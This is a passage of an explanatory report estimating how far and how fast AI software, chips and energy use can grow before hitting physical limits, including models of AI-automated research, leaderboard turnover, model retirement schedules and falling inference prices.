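In March 2025, Davidson and colleagues had estimated about 12 OOMs by nearly the same method, starting from OpenAI's future GPT-6. They assumed that the ratio of GPT-6's training compute to GPT-4's would be the same as the ratio of GPT-4's to GPT-2's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives Epoch AI's estimates for those two models, 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, a ratio of about 11,000. Multiplying GPT-4's compute by that ratio gives 2.3 × 10^29 FLOP, and Davidson and colleagues used 10^29.

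That is 5 OOMs more than a human lifetime of learning. They added the same 4 to 10 OOMs for improvements beyond the brain, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. The two estimates share their most uncertain part, so they don't confirm each other.

OpenAI began releasing a GPT-6 model in September 2026 but has published no figure for its training. The largest published estimate for any model is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 200 times less than Davidson and colleagues assumed. With that figure, the sum becomes:

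- From the model to the brain: 5 × 10^26 / 10^24 = 500, or 2.7 OOMs.
- Beyond the brain: 4 to 10 OOMs.
- Total: 6.7 to 12.7 OOMs, with a midpoint just under 10.

Davidson and colleagues put the ceiling 4 to 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs) above the brain, regardless of how much computation any particular model used. A smaller training run therefore changes only the starting point, and the drop of 2.3 OOMs doesn't lower the ceiling.

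What the new starting point implies depends on how good the model is. If a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP can do what they expected of one trained with 10^29, then software has already covered 2.3 of the 12 OOMs. If it can do less than a human expert, then its training falls short of human learning by more than 2.7 OOMs. The arithmetic can't distinguish between these cases. Replacing one assumption moves the answer by a factor of 200, which is small compared with the factor of a million between the two ends of the shared guess.

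### Limits that people can prove or measure

For some narrow tasks, the best possible performance is known. In 2007 researchers at the University of Alberta announced that they had solved checkers, showing that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. No program can do better than a draw against a perfect opponent, even with unlimited hardware. A later program could still find the same moves with less computation or set better traps for opponents who make mistakes.

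A perfect score on a test is also a maximum, but a less interesting one, because later models can still improve at everything else. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most tests of AI models stop being informative within months or years, because the best models get nearly everything right. Two models can both get full marks on an easy test while differing greatly on a harder one.

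Computer scientists have proved more general limits for many standard problems, such as sorting. A list of five names can be in 120 different orders. Each comparison of two names has two possible results, so six comparisons can distinguish at most 64 orders. Any method that sorts by comparing names therefore needs at least seven comparisons for some lists of five.

The same reasoning gives a minimum of about 18.5 million comparisons for a list of a million names. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, needs at most about 19 million. After more than half a century of research on sorting, a new method could reduce the number of comparisons in the worst case by at most about 2.5%.

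*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traced the history of 113 such problems through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. About half had improved little or not at all since the first known method, while 14% had improved enormously. The paper suggested that some methods might already be optimal but didn't count them.

A follow-up study, *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021), looked up the best proven minimum amount of computation for each of the 113 problems and compared it with what the best known method uses. The two match for 64% of the problems, and the gap is small for another 15%. Only four problems have room for an exponential improvement.

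One of these problems, finding the best order for multiplying a chain of tables of numbers, shows how the gap can close. A computer can start with any neighbouring pair, and the order affects the amount of work. In Liu's example, with tables of 6 by 5, 5 by 8 and 8 by 4, one order takes 432 steps and the other 280. Checking every order takes exponentially longer as the chain grows. In 1973 a new method found the best order in time roughly proportional to the cube of the chain's length, and by the early 1980s another had reduced the growth to little more than proportional to the length. In the 1990s two proofs showed that no method could do fundamentally better.

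These results are much firmer than guesses, but they cover less than the percentages suggest. A match means only that the running time of the best method and the proven minimum grow at the same rate as the problem gets larger, so a program could still become 100 times faster. About 15% of the minimums also depend on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Liu considered only exact solutions to textbook problems, in the worst case. Methods that find a good approximation, including neural networks, can be much faster.

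Nobody has proven a useful minimum number of steps even for the arithmetic inside neural networks. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The only minimum Liu lists is the trivial one that a program must read its input, here two million numbers. Faster methods exist on paper, but Sherry and Thompson point out that the best have such large overheads that nobody uses them. A tight minimum for multiplying tables still wouldn't limit AI, because a better model might need fewer multiplications.

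The Chinchilla formula also sets a limit, because the loss never falls below E, however large N and D become. The DeepMind paper estimated E at 1.69. At that loss, predicting the next piece of text is as uncertain as picking among about five equally likely options. Some floor must exist, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. But the value of E was extrapolated beyond the data, and a different kind of model could have a lower one.

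The floor also has little to do with usefulness. According to the formula, the Chinchilla model of 2022, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion pieces of text, had a loss of about 1.94, only 0.25 above the minimum. Models have become much more capable since then, partly because small gains in prediction can matter a great deal. Developers also now train models to get correct answers and complete tasks, not just to imitate text.

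### How fast software is improving

The rate of recent progress is easier to measure than how much improvement remains possible, but estimates of that rate still differ by more than a factor of ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given performance roughly 2- to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study that is also the source of the standard threefold estimate.

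Ho, Denain and colleagues find faster progress. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, which lets them compare models that never took the same test. A model's expected score on a test depends on the difference between its capability C and the test's difficulty D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α reflects how widely the test's questions vary in difficulty. When C equals D, the model gets about half the marks. This scale makes it possible to compare how much computation models from different years needed to reach the same capability. Estimates of the improvement range from none to 50-fold a year, with about 9-fold (3 to 40) for developers with the best algorithms.

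MIRI's estimate of 16- to 60-fold is based only on record holders, the models that reached a given capability with less training computation than any before them. The post draws a line through the record holders at each level of capability. The median line gives 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the levels its author trusts most gives 60-fold. For the following year, the author expects about 20-fold, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

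Part of the disagreement is about what counts as software. The threefold figure covers only the main training run. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis which found that a single refinement made after that run often helped more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and occasionally about as much as a hundredfold increase. Some of the refinements in MIRI's figure work by letting a model reason at length before it answers. This moves some of the computation from training to use, so comparing only training computation overstates the saving.

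Catching up is also easier than leading. A developer who wants to match last year's best model knows that it can be done and can train a small model on the larger one's answers. Later models may also have had more training on the tests themselves. MIRI's estimate therefore shows fairly well how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls, but it is a poor guide to how fast the best software improves.

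The rate of improvement also depends on the task. Eth and Davidson list studies in which training efficiency doubled every 9 to 16 months for image recognition, every 4 to 6 months for translation, and every 25 days for the video game Dota. Doubling every 25 days would multiply efficiency by about 25,000 in a year. The studies of games and translation were rougher and covered shorter periods, and a new field can improve very fast while its methods are still poor.

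The most important complication for fixed hardware is that some innovations save more compute in larger training runs. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, two of these may account for most of the efficiency gain in language models from 2017 to 2023: the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the type behind nearly all current language models, and the Chinchilla paper's better balance between parameters and training data.

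Suppose a new algorithm halves the computation needed for a training run of 10^20 FLOP and cuts it by a factor of 20 for a run of 10^24 FLOP. A developer who moves from the smaller run to the larger over several years will see the algorithm's advantage grow tenfold without any new invention. The computation used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so part of the apparent progress in software comes from more hardware. That part would stop if the hardware stopped growing, and the measured rates therefore probably overstate how fast software could improve on a fixed stock of chips.

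Progress should also slow as a field nears its limit. Liu reports that researchers found faster methods for 33% of the known textbook problems in the 1970s, but only 7% in the 2010s. AI software has shown no such slowdown so far, and estimates of its rate of progress that include recent models are higher than older ones. But the newer studies use different methods, and developers have kept adding researchers and chips, which could keep progress fast even as each improvement becomes harder to find. The lack of a slowdown is therefore only weak evidence that the limit is far away.

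## How long it would take to reach the limits

An estimate of when AI progress would end has to account for both the remaining gains in efficiency and the building of more chips and power plants, because building could continue after efficiency stops improving.

### Growth by building more

Davidson and colleagues estimate that there is room for a 300,000-fold build-out on Earth, or about 5 OOMs. Data centres use 1–1.5% of the world's electricity, and between a tenth and a fifth of them run AI, so AI chips use 0.1–0.3%. A 100-fold rise would bring that share to 10–30%, and the remaining factor of 3,000 comes from solar power. Collecting the Sun's whole output in space would add a factor of a billion, or 9 more OOMs.

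The 3,000-fold figure is generous. The world economy uses about 20 terawatts, and 3,000 times that is almost two-thirds of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Covering all land with solar panels that are 25% efficient would supply about 7,000 terawatts, or 350 times present use. Using that limit instead would reduce the room for growth on Earth to about 4.5 OOMs.

Waste heat could limit growth sooner, because nearly all the energy that computers use ends up as heat. Solar power would reduce this problem, since the ground would have absorbed most of that energy anyway, but dark panels can absorb more sunlight than the land under them. If panels covered all land and reflected ten percentage points less sunlight than the ground did, they would add about 5 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the planet, compared with about 4 from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

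All the energy from nuclear power, or from solar power beamed down from orbit, ends up as extra heat on Earth. At 100 times present energy use, this would add about 4 watts per square metre. At 3,000 times, it would add nearly 120, and the planet would have to warm by about 30°C to radiate it away. The practical limit on growth from these sources is therefore closer to 100-fold than to 3,000-fold.

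Computers in space wouldn't heat the Earth, but they would need enormous radiators. A surface at 300 kelvin radiates about 460 watts per square metre. Radiating the Sun's entire output at that temperature would take a surface as large as that of a sphere 1.7 times as wide as the Earth's orbit. Even at one kilogram per square metre, the radiators would weigh more than Mars. Running them at 600 kelvin would reduce their area 16-fold, but it would also double the minimum energy needed to erase each bit.

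Davidson and colleagues add these gains to their estimates for software and chips:

| Source of growth | OOMs | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 18 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| More chips, using the Sun's whole output | 9 | 32 |

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) converts these numbers into jumps in capability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Software would provide about four such jumps, chip technology two, and chip production between two and five. This assumes that capability keeps rising with effective compute as it has in recent years.

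The totals depend on uncertain assumptions. Starting from the largest known training run lowers the software figure to about 10 OOMs. Counting 320 erased bits per FLOP lowers the chip figure to 5, and putting panels only on land lowers the energy figure to 4.5. Together, these changes would lower the total for Earth from 23 OOMs to 19.5, a more than thousandfold reduction, but they would shorten the time to reach the limits by a much smaller factor.

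### The time to each limit at recent rates

If something grows by a constant percentage each year, the time it needs to reach a limit is:

years = log(remaining gain) / log(yearly growth factor)

When the H100 came out in 2022, chips had a 207-fold gain left before the CMOS ceiling, or 7.7 doublings. At Koomey's doubling time of 2.7 years, these would take 21 years, until about 2043. Starting from the B300 of 2025, with about 140-fold left at 16 bits, gives 19 years, until about 2044.

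Newer growth rates give a wider range. The table below starts from the B300 for the CMOS ceiling and uses Davidson and colleagues' gap of 6.5 OOMs for the Landauer limit:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to the CMOS ceiling | Years to the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (Epoch AI, leading AI chips) | 15 | 44 |
| 29% (Koomey's 2.7-year doubling) | 19 | 58 |
| 22% (16-bit, 2017 to 2025) | 25 | 75 |
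| 13% (16-bit, 2022 to 2025) | 40 | 122 |

The last two rates are better guides to the long run because they leave out the gains from switching to shorter numbers, which will soon run out. But they are based on only a few chips. The Landauer column also assumes that a successor to CMOS arrives in time to keep the trend going, and none is ready.

The date of reaching the CMOS ceiling depends more on the rate of improvement than on exactly where the ceiling is. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the ceiling could be off by a factor of five in either direction, which would move the date by about six years at Koomey's rate. Lowering the rate from 40% to 13% would delay it by about 25 years.

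For software, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several newer estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. They also calculate that algorithms cut the compute needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. These rates give the following times for a gain of 12 OOMs:

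| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Years for 12 OOMs |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (main training run, small models) | 68 |
| 2.5-fold (main training run, largest models) | 30 |
| 3-fold (the standard estimate) | 25 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 22 |
| 6-fold (top of the *International AI Safety Report* range) | 15 |
| 10-fold (all stages of training, Epoch AI, 2026) | 12 |

The 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold rates both come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The slower rate could be the most relevant if hardware stopped growing, because new algorithms would no longer gain from larger training runs.

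The energy limit would take longest to reach. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the world's AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year, so their electricity use would more than double each year if efficiency improves by 40% a year. The electricity used by each year's new chips seems to be growing more slowly, by about 80% a year. At these rates, AI's share of the world's electricity would rise 100-fold in five to eight years.

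After that, AI could use more energy only as fast as the world produced more. If total energy capture grew by 3% a year, the 3,000-fold increase would take 270 years. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Growing by 23 OOMs in 23 years at that rate would require the world's energy supply to grow as fast as a young industry that still uses less than 1% of the world's electricity.

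### How AI research could shorten these times

All these rates come from a period when people did most of the research. Davidson and Houlden simulate what would happen if an AI company replaced each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. They keep the company's hardware fixed and use three equations:

growth of S per unit of time = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)

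L = dS

S is the level of software, R is the research input, L is research labour (the amount of thinking that goes into research), and C is the compute available for experiments. The letters a, b, c and d are constants. The last equation creates the feedback, because software that is twice as good provides twice as much research labour.

Three exponents determine whether progress speeds up. The first, λ, is below 1 because researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way and duplicate work. The second, β, reflects how much harder improvements are to find as software gets better. The third, α, is the importance of thinking relative to experiments. Combining the equations shows that each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. The returns to software R&D are:

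r = λα/β

When r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. Davidson and Houlden's middle values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2, so each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. If β were 0.5, meaning that improvements became harder to find twice as steeply, r would be 0.6 and each doubling would take 15% longer than the last.

Davidson and Houlden start their estimate of r from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They raise this figure to 4, because better training also makes models more capable and developers keep improving models after the main training run. They then lower it to 1.2, because hardware would no longer grow and discoveries would become harder. Several of these steps are judgement calls, and their range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, includes both acceleration and slowdown.

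Replacing the researchers with AIs also causes a sudden speed-up at the start. With the middle values, the AIs provide 900 times as much thinking but make progress only about 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up 2.8-fold, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up, with a median of 8.

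### Why r must fall near the limit

If r stayed at 1.2 forever, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. If the first doubling took a month and each later one took 3.4% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than two and a half years. This can't happen on fixed hardware, because there is a best possible program for that hardware. Once researchers have found it, more research can't produce another doubling, so r must be zero.

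Davidson and Houlden subtract the same amount from r after each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. Progress speeds up until then and slows down after that.

Suppose the limit is 20 doublings away, a gain of about a million-fold, and the first doubling takes a month. Under Davidson and Houlden's rule, with their middle values, the first ten doublings take about ten months and the next five take about ten more. The last five take about 18 years, including 13 years for the final one. An AI company could therefore get through most of the doublings in under two years and still need about another 18 to reach the limit.

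This long final stretch depends on how r falls, which nobody has measured. Davidson and Houlden warn that their rule could be too aggressive or too conservative. If r stayed high until just before the ceiling, progress would stop much more suddenly.

They ran the simulation many times with values drawn from their ranges. At least three years of AI progress at recent rates fit into one year in 57% of runs, and at least ten years did in 18%. For the same progress in four months, the figures were 41% and 12%. They advise reading these results to one significant figure at most, so about 60% and 20% for a single year. Fitting ten years of progress into one requires a distant ceiling and returns that stay high until close to it, which they consider plausible but unlikely.

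### How fast a feedback loop can run

Each round of self-improvement takes time, because an AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can help. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, AI can't become infinitely capable in a finite time, however much each generation improves.

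Even if each generation takes a minimum amount of time, AI could reach a finite limit quickly. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of its present level. Capability would then rise to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3 million and about 10^13, a gain of more than 12 orders of magnitude in six generations. Training a leading model takes about three months, according to Forethought, so six generations could take 18 months. Nobody has evidence that improvements would grow like this, but the example shows that training time alone doesn't guarantee that the software limit is decades away.

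Hardware takes longer. Forethought estimates that it takes many months to introduce a new chip technology into factories and produce a useful number of chips with it, and years to build new factories. But it thinks progress is more likely to accelerate in hardware, with a chance of about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, compared with 50% for software. One reason is that each doubling of spending on hardware research has historically led to about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For production, twice as many robots could build twice as many factories, and better robots could build even more.

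Those historical returns came from a period when chips were far from their limits. If AI research cut the doubling time of chip efficiency from 2.7 years to one, the CMOS ceiling would be about 7 years away and the Landauer limit about 22. As engineers approached either limit, r for hardware would have to fall, just as it does for software.

### What could slow progress sooner

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this need as one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself. A million AI researchers can keep making progress on the same hardware if extra thinking can replace experiments, but most of them will have to wait for chips if every new idea needs a large test run.

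Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether thinking can substitute for compute in AI research. In their basic model, the two can substitute for each other, but in a version that accounts for frontier experiments growing along with the largest models, each needs the other. The result therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Davidson and Houlden take a middle position in their simulation and describe it as an important assumption.

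Better algorithms may also need bigger computers to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute used for training. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 does nothing. They suggest a less pessimistic explanation too: researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because hardware kept growing, and might find different ones if it stopped.

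Even rapid progress can end early if AI improves only some parts of the work. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient. Training still needs just over half as much compute as before. Some parts also have little room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip software that already runs at 50% of the possible efficiency, so it can improve only twofold. They expect such limits to produce growth spurts that fade unless AI also learns to improve the parts that limit overall progress.

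Moving data could become a similar bottleneck in hardware. The ratio of arithmetic performance to memory speed in Nvidia's best chips has grown about 30% a year. If this continued for 20 years, a chip would have to use each number it fetched about 190 times as often as it does now to run at full speed. The CMOS estimate leaves out memory, so further gains could stop being useful before the transistors reach their limit.

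There is also a limit to how much people will spend. An industry that uses 1% of the world's economic output and doubles its spending every year would need all of that output in less than seven years. Investors would have to see large returns well before then. Local opposition can also slow construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

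### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI progress can yet speed up without more people or chips. The condition is that three numbers, multiplied together, exceed 1:

- the return to research, meaning how fast software improves relative to the growth in research effort;
- the increase in research effort from a given gain in AI capability;
- the gain in capability from better algorithms.

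The measure of capability here is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Both software efficiency and research effort have grown roughly threefold a year, so the return to research is about 1. Past models suggest a value of 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability. Progress would then sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

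The available evidence suggests that productivity rises by about 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI's effect on programmers' productivity was close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8, a later Anthropic model, scores 16 points higher, and engineers at Anthropic have reported that AI now makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain.

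Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. If AI had only doubled the engineers' productivity, the gain would be about 4% per point. But the threshold depends on the rate of software progress. If efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to keep rising. The calculation is therefore reasonable evidence that the feedback was too weak until recently, but a poor basis for predicting how long it will remain so.

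A group including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark takes the possibility of a rapid acceleration more seriously. In GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, they argue that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now work on the most advanced AI. They say preliminary evidence suggests this could overcome diminishing returns and the difficulty of automating some tasks.

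Dong Jing's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report, gives the paper's central estimates of r as about 1.2 to 1.9. If AI research became fully automated and r stayed in that range, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report that draws on coverage by Axios, the group acknowledges that hardware constraints, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent this acceleration.

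The two papers disagree less than they might seem to. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is while people still do much of the research, and Hinton and the others consider what could happen after AI has taken over all of it. Neither paper gives a reason to think r would stay above 1 all the way to the limit.

### Which limits are decades away

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who also worked on the CMOS estimate, ask whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, or roughly 30% a year. They accept that physical limits must eventually stop such growth, but they don't find this a convincing reason to think it won't happen this century.

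Physics probably leaves room for explosive growth to begin. Ten years of 30% annual growth would make the economy about 14 times as large, well within what solar power could support. But if energy use grew at the same rate, it would reach 350 times its present level in 22 years and 3,000 times in 31. Explosive growth that began by the middle of the century could therefore run into limits on Earth before the century ended, unless the economy also produced much more from each joule.

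At recent rates, the CMOS ceiling is about 15 to 40 years away and the software limit is usually 12 to 30, or longer if hardware stops growing. The Landauer limit is more than 40 years away, and using all the solar energy available on Earth would take centuries. The software estimate is the least reliable because both the distance to the limit and the speed of progress are uncertain. If automated research made software progress ten times as fast as the standard threefold a year, and sustained that pace, 12 orders of magnitude would take two and a half years.

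Progress in chips and energy depends more on how fast people or robots can build things than progress in software does, so even very capable AI researchers would probably need longer to reach the limits of chips and energy. If software reached its limit first, AI could still improve through better chips and more of them, though probably more slowly.

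## How quickly AI models replace one another today

If AI were close to any of these limits, it should be getting harder for new models to beat old ones, but the record of released models shows no sign of that yet. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable language model for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead has since changed 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

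### How long a model keeps the lead

These figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues used to measure the effect of better algorithms. One version of the index uses 41 tests. Epoch AI builds the index with a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues that puts models on a single scale even when they took different tests. Suppose model A gets 80% on an easy test and 30% on a hard one, while model B takes only the hard test and gets 50%. B would probably have beaten A on the easy test too, so B ranks higher.

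A model needs results from at least four tests to get a score. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and the scale has no maximum. When the index was new, five extra points corresponded to being able to complete tasks roughly twice as long, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

According to scores and release dates published by Epoch AI, 17 models set a new record between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The first 16 led for a median of 48 days. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the shortest lead, at 16 days, and OpenAI's o1 had the longest, at 104 days. In eight of the 17 changes, OpenAI overtook its own previous model.

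Fable 5 still led in early August. By mid-November the top two models were Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The count is therefore at least 18, and probably higher, since both companies released other models in between. It is hard to update the count exactly because Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November, and even under the old method, new results could shift the scores of old models.

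Many of these changes were also very small. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, and four of the 17 new leaders won by less than one point. In all but two of the changes, the 90% uncertainty ranges of the old and new leaders overlap, so a different choice of tests could have produced a different list of leaders.

The overall rise is much more certain. The top score went from 126 to 162 in a little over three years, while the uncertainty in a single score is usually a few points. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, the record has risen at a fairly steady 14 points a year. Models without this kind of reasoning had improved by 6 points a year.

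We can't infer where the limit is from a straight line over two years. In the simulation by Davidson and Houlden, most of the doublings come quickly and only the last few take a long time, so progress could be fast whether the limit is near or distant. A slowdown wouldn't prove that the limit is near either, because a shortage of chips or a decision to pause training could also cause it.

### From release to retirement

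A model that loses the lead usually stays in service for a long time. Claude 3 Opus led for 40 days, but customers could use it for another 21 months. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists when the company announced and carried out each retirement. Combined with Epoch AI's release dates, this gives the following history for Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized line:

| Model | Released | Retirement announced | Retired | Months in service |
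|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 29 Feb 2024 | 21 Jan 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 13 Aug 2025 | 28 Oct 2025 | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 28 Oct 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 14 Apr 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sept 2025 | 30 Sept 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 (planned) | 14 |

Anthropic released a better successor to Claude 3 Sonnet within four months but kept the older model available for another 13 months. It gave customers six months' notice of the retirement. For the last two models in the table, it gave about two months' notice, close to its promised minimum of 60 days.

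Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, lasted 25 months, longer than any of these. But its successor, Claude 3.5 Haiku, lasted only 16 months, so small models don't always last long.

Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, so a retirement doesn't prove that nobody wanted the old model. The company acknowledges that people who value a particular model have to switch, and that researchers can no longer continue studies with it. It keeps the retired models' weights (their learned parameters) and hopes to make past models publicly available again. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they run. A developer can't fully retire a model whose weights it has published, because other people can keep running copies.

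In all these cases, people decide when to retire a model, so the date depends on company policy, the number of available chips, and whether newer models do the same work better or more cheaply.

### The price of the same capability

A new model can also make an old one obsolete by doing equally good work for less money. *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, estimates how fast the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen since 2023. According to Pplware's Portuguese news report *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Emberson and Roodman tracked over time the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They counted the full cost of answering, including the text a model writes while it reasons.

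The price fell by about 47% per quarter, which compounds to the 13-fold annual drop that Epoch AI reports. By comparison, DNA sequencing prices fell 1.84-fold per year from 2001 to 2025, and lithium-ion battery prices fell 1.16-fold per year from 1991 to 2024.

The most striking example is the drop in the price of scoring 81% on a set of doctoral-level science questions. An OpenAI model released in January 2025 reached this score at about 30 cents per question. (Pplware calls the model o3, but in Epoch AI's table that date belongs to the smaller o3-mini.) Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. That is almost 100-fold per year, far faster than the average declines of about 7- to 9-fold per year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

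Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the average decline is 66% per quarter at first and 32% after two years, or about 75-fold and 5-fold per year. Emberson and Roodman suggest, but didn't test, that the decline slows because the first company to reach a new level can charge extra only until competitors catch up. The decline would also slow if prices were approaching a physical minimum, but Emberson and Roodman's explanation is simpler, and a price that still falls 5-fold a year isn't close to its minimum.

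Older estimates often use the price per token. A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one, that a model reads or writes. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of matching the performance of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens in about two years.

The price per token can be misleading because models use very different numbers of tokens for the same task. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. In December, GPT-5.2 used only about 5 million for the same score. Epoch AI calculates that the total cost fell by about two-thirds. Since GPT-5.2 used roughly a ninth as many tokens, the price per token must have about tripled.

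A new model with cheap tokens can still cost more to run if it reasons at great length. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running the most advanced models has risen even though the price per token has fallen. Someone who always uses the best model may therefore pay more each year, even as the price of matching last year's quality falls sharply.

Some of the price decline comes from competition rather than better technology. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* notes that competition can lower prices only to the competitive level, whereas innovation could continue for longer. To separate the two effects, the paper examines models that anyone can run, because no seller can charge much more than such a model costs to operate.

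Better chips explain only a small part of the decline. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a factor of almost 9 for better software, smaller models and lower profit margins.

Luna's price shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart. It cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens when it came out on 9 July 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models. By 30 July, OpenAI had cut both prices by 80%. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that faster low-level chip software had reduced its serving costs by 20%. That saving would account for only a quarter of the price cut, so OpenAI must have found other savings or accepted a lower margin.

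After the price cut, Luna offered roughly the capability of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's main model four months earlier, at a small model's price. Latent Space, a newsletter about AI engineering, cites a comparison in which both models score 51 on Artificial Analysis's index. Their scores on Epoch AI's index are also almost equal, at 156.2 for Luna and 156.5 for GPT-5.4.

### When an older, smaller model is still the best choice

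A simple task shows why losing the lead is so different from becoming obsolete. Suppose a company uses AI to sort customer messages into categories. Each message is 500 tokens long and the model replies with 20 tokens. At list prices from July to September 2026, a million messages would cost:

| Model | Released | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of a million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
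| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | $0.25 / $1.50 | $155 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, at launch | July 2026 | $1.00 / $6.00 | $620 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | July 2026 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $124 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $4.00 / $20.00 | $2,400 |

The Opus price comes from Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. If all these models sort the messages equally well, the company has no reason to pay 15 times as much for Opus 5.5 as for Flash-Lite, Google's small model from half a year earlier. To compete, Opus would have to fall in price by about 94%, to around $0.26 and $1.29 per million tokens.

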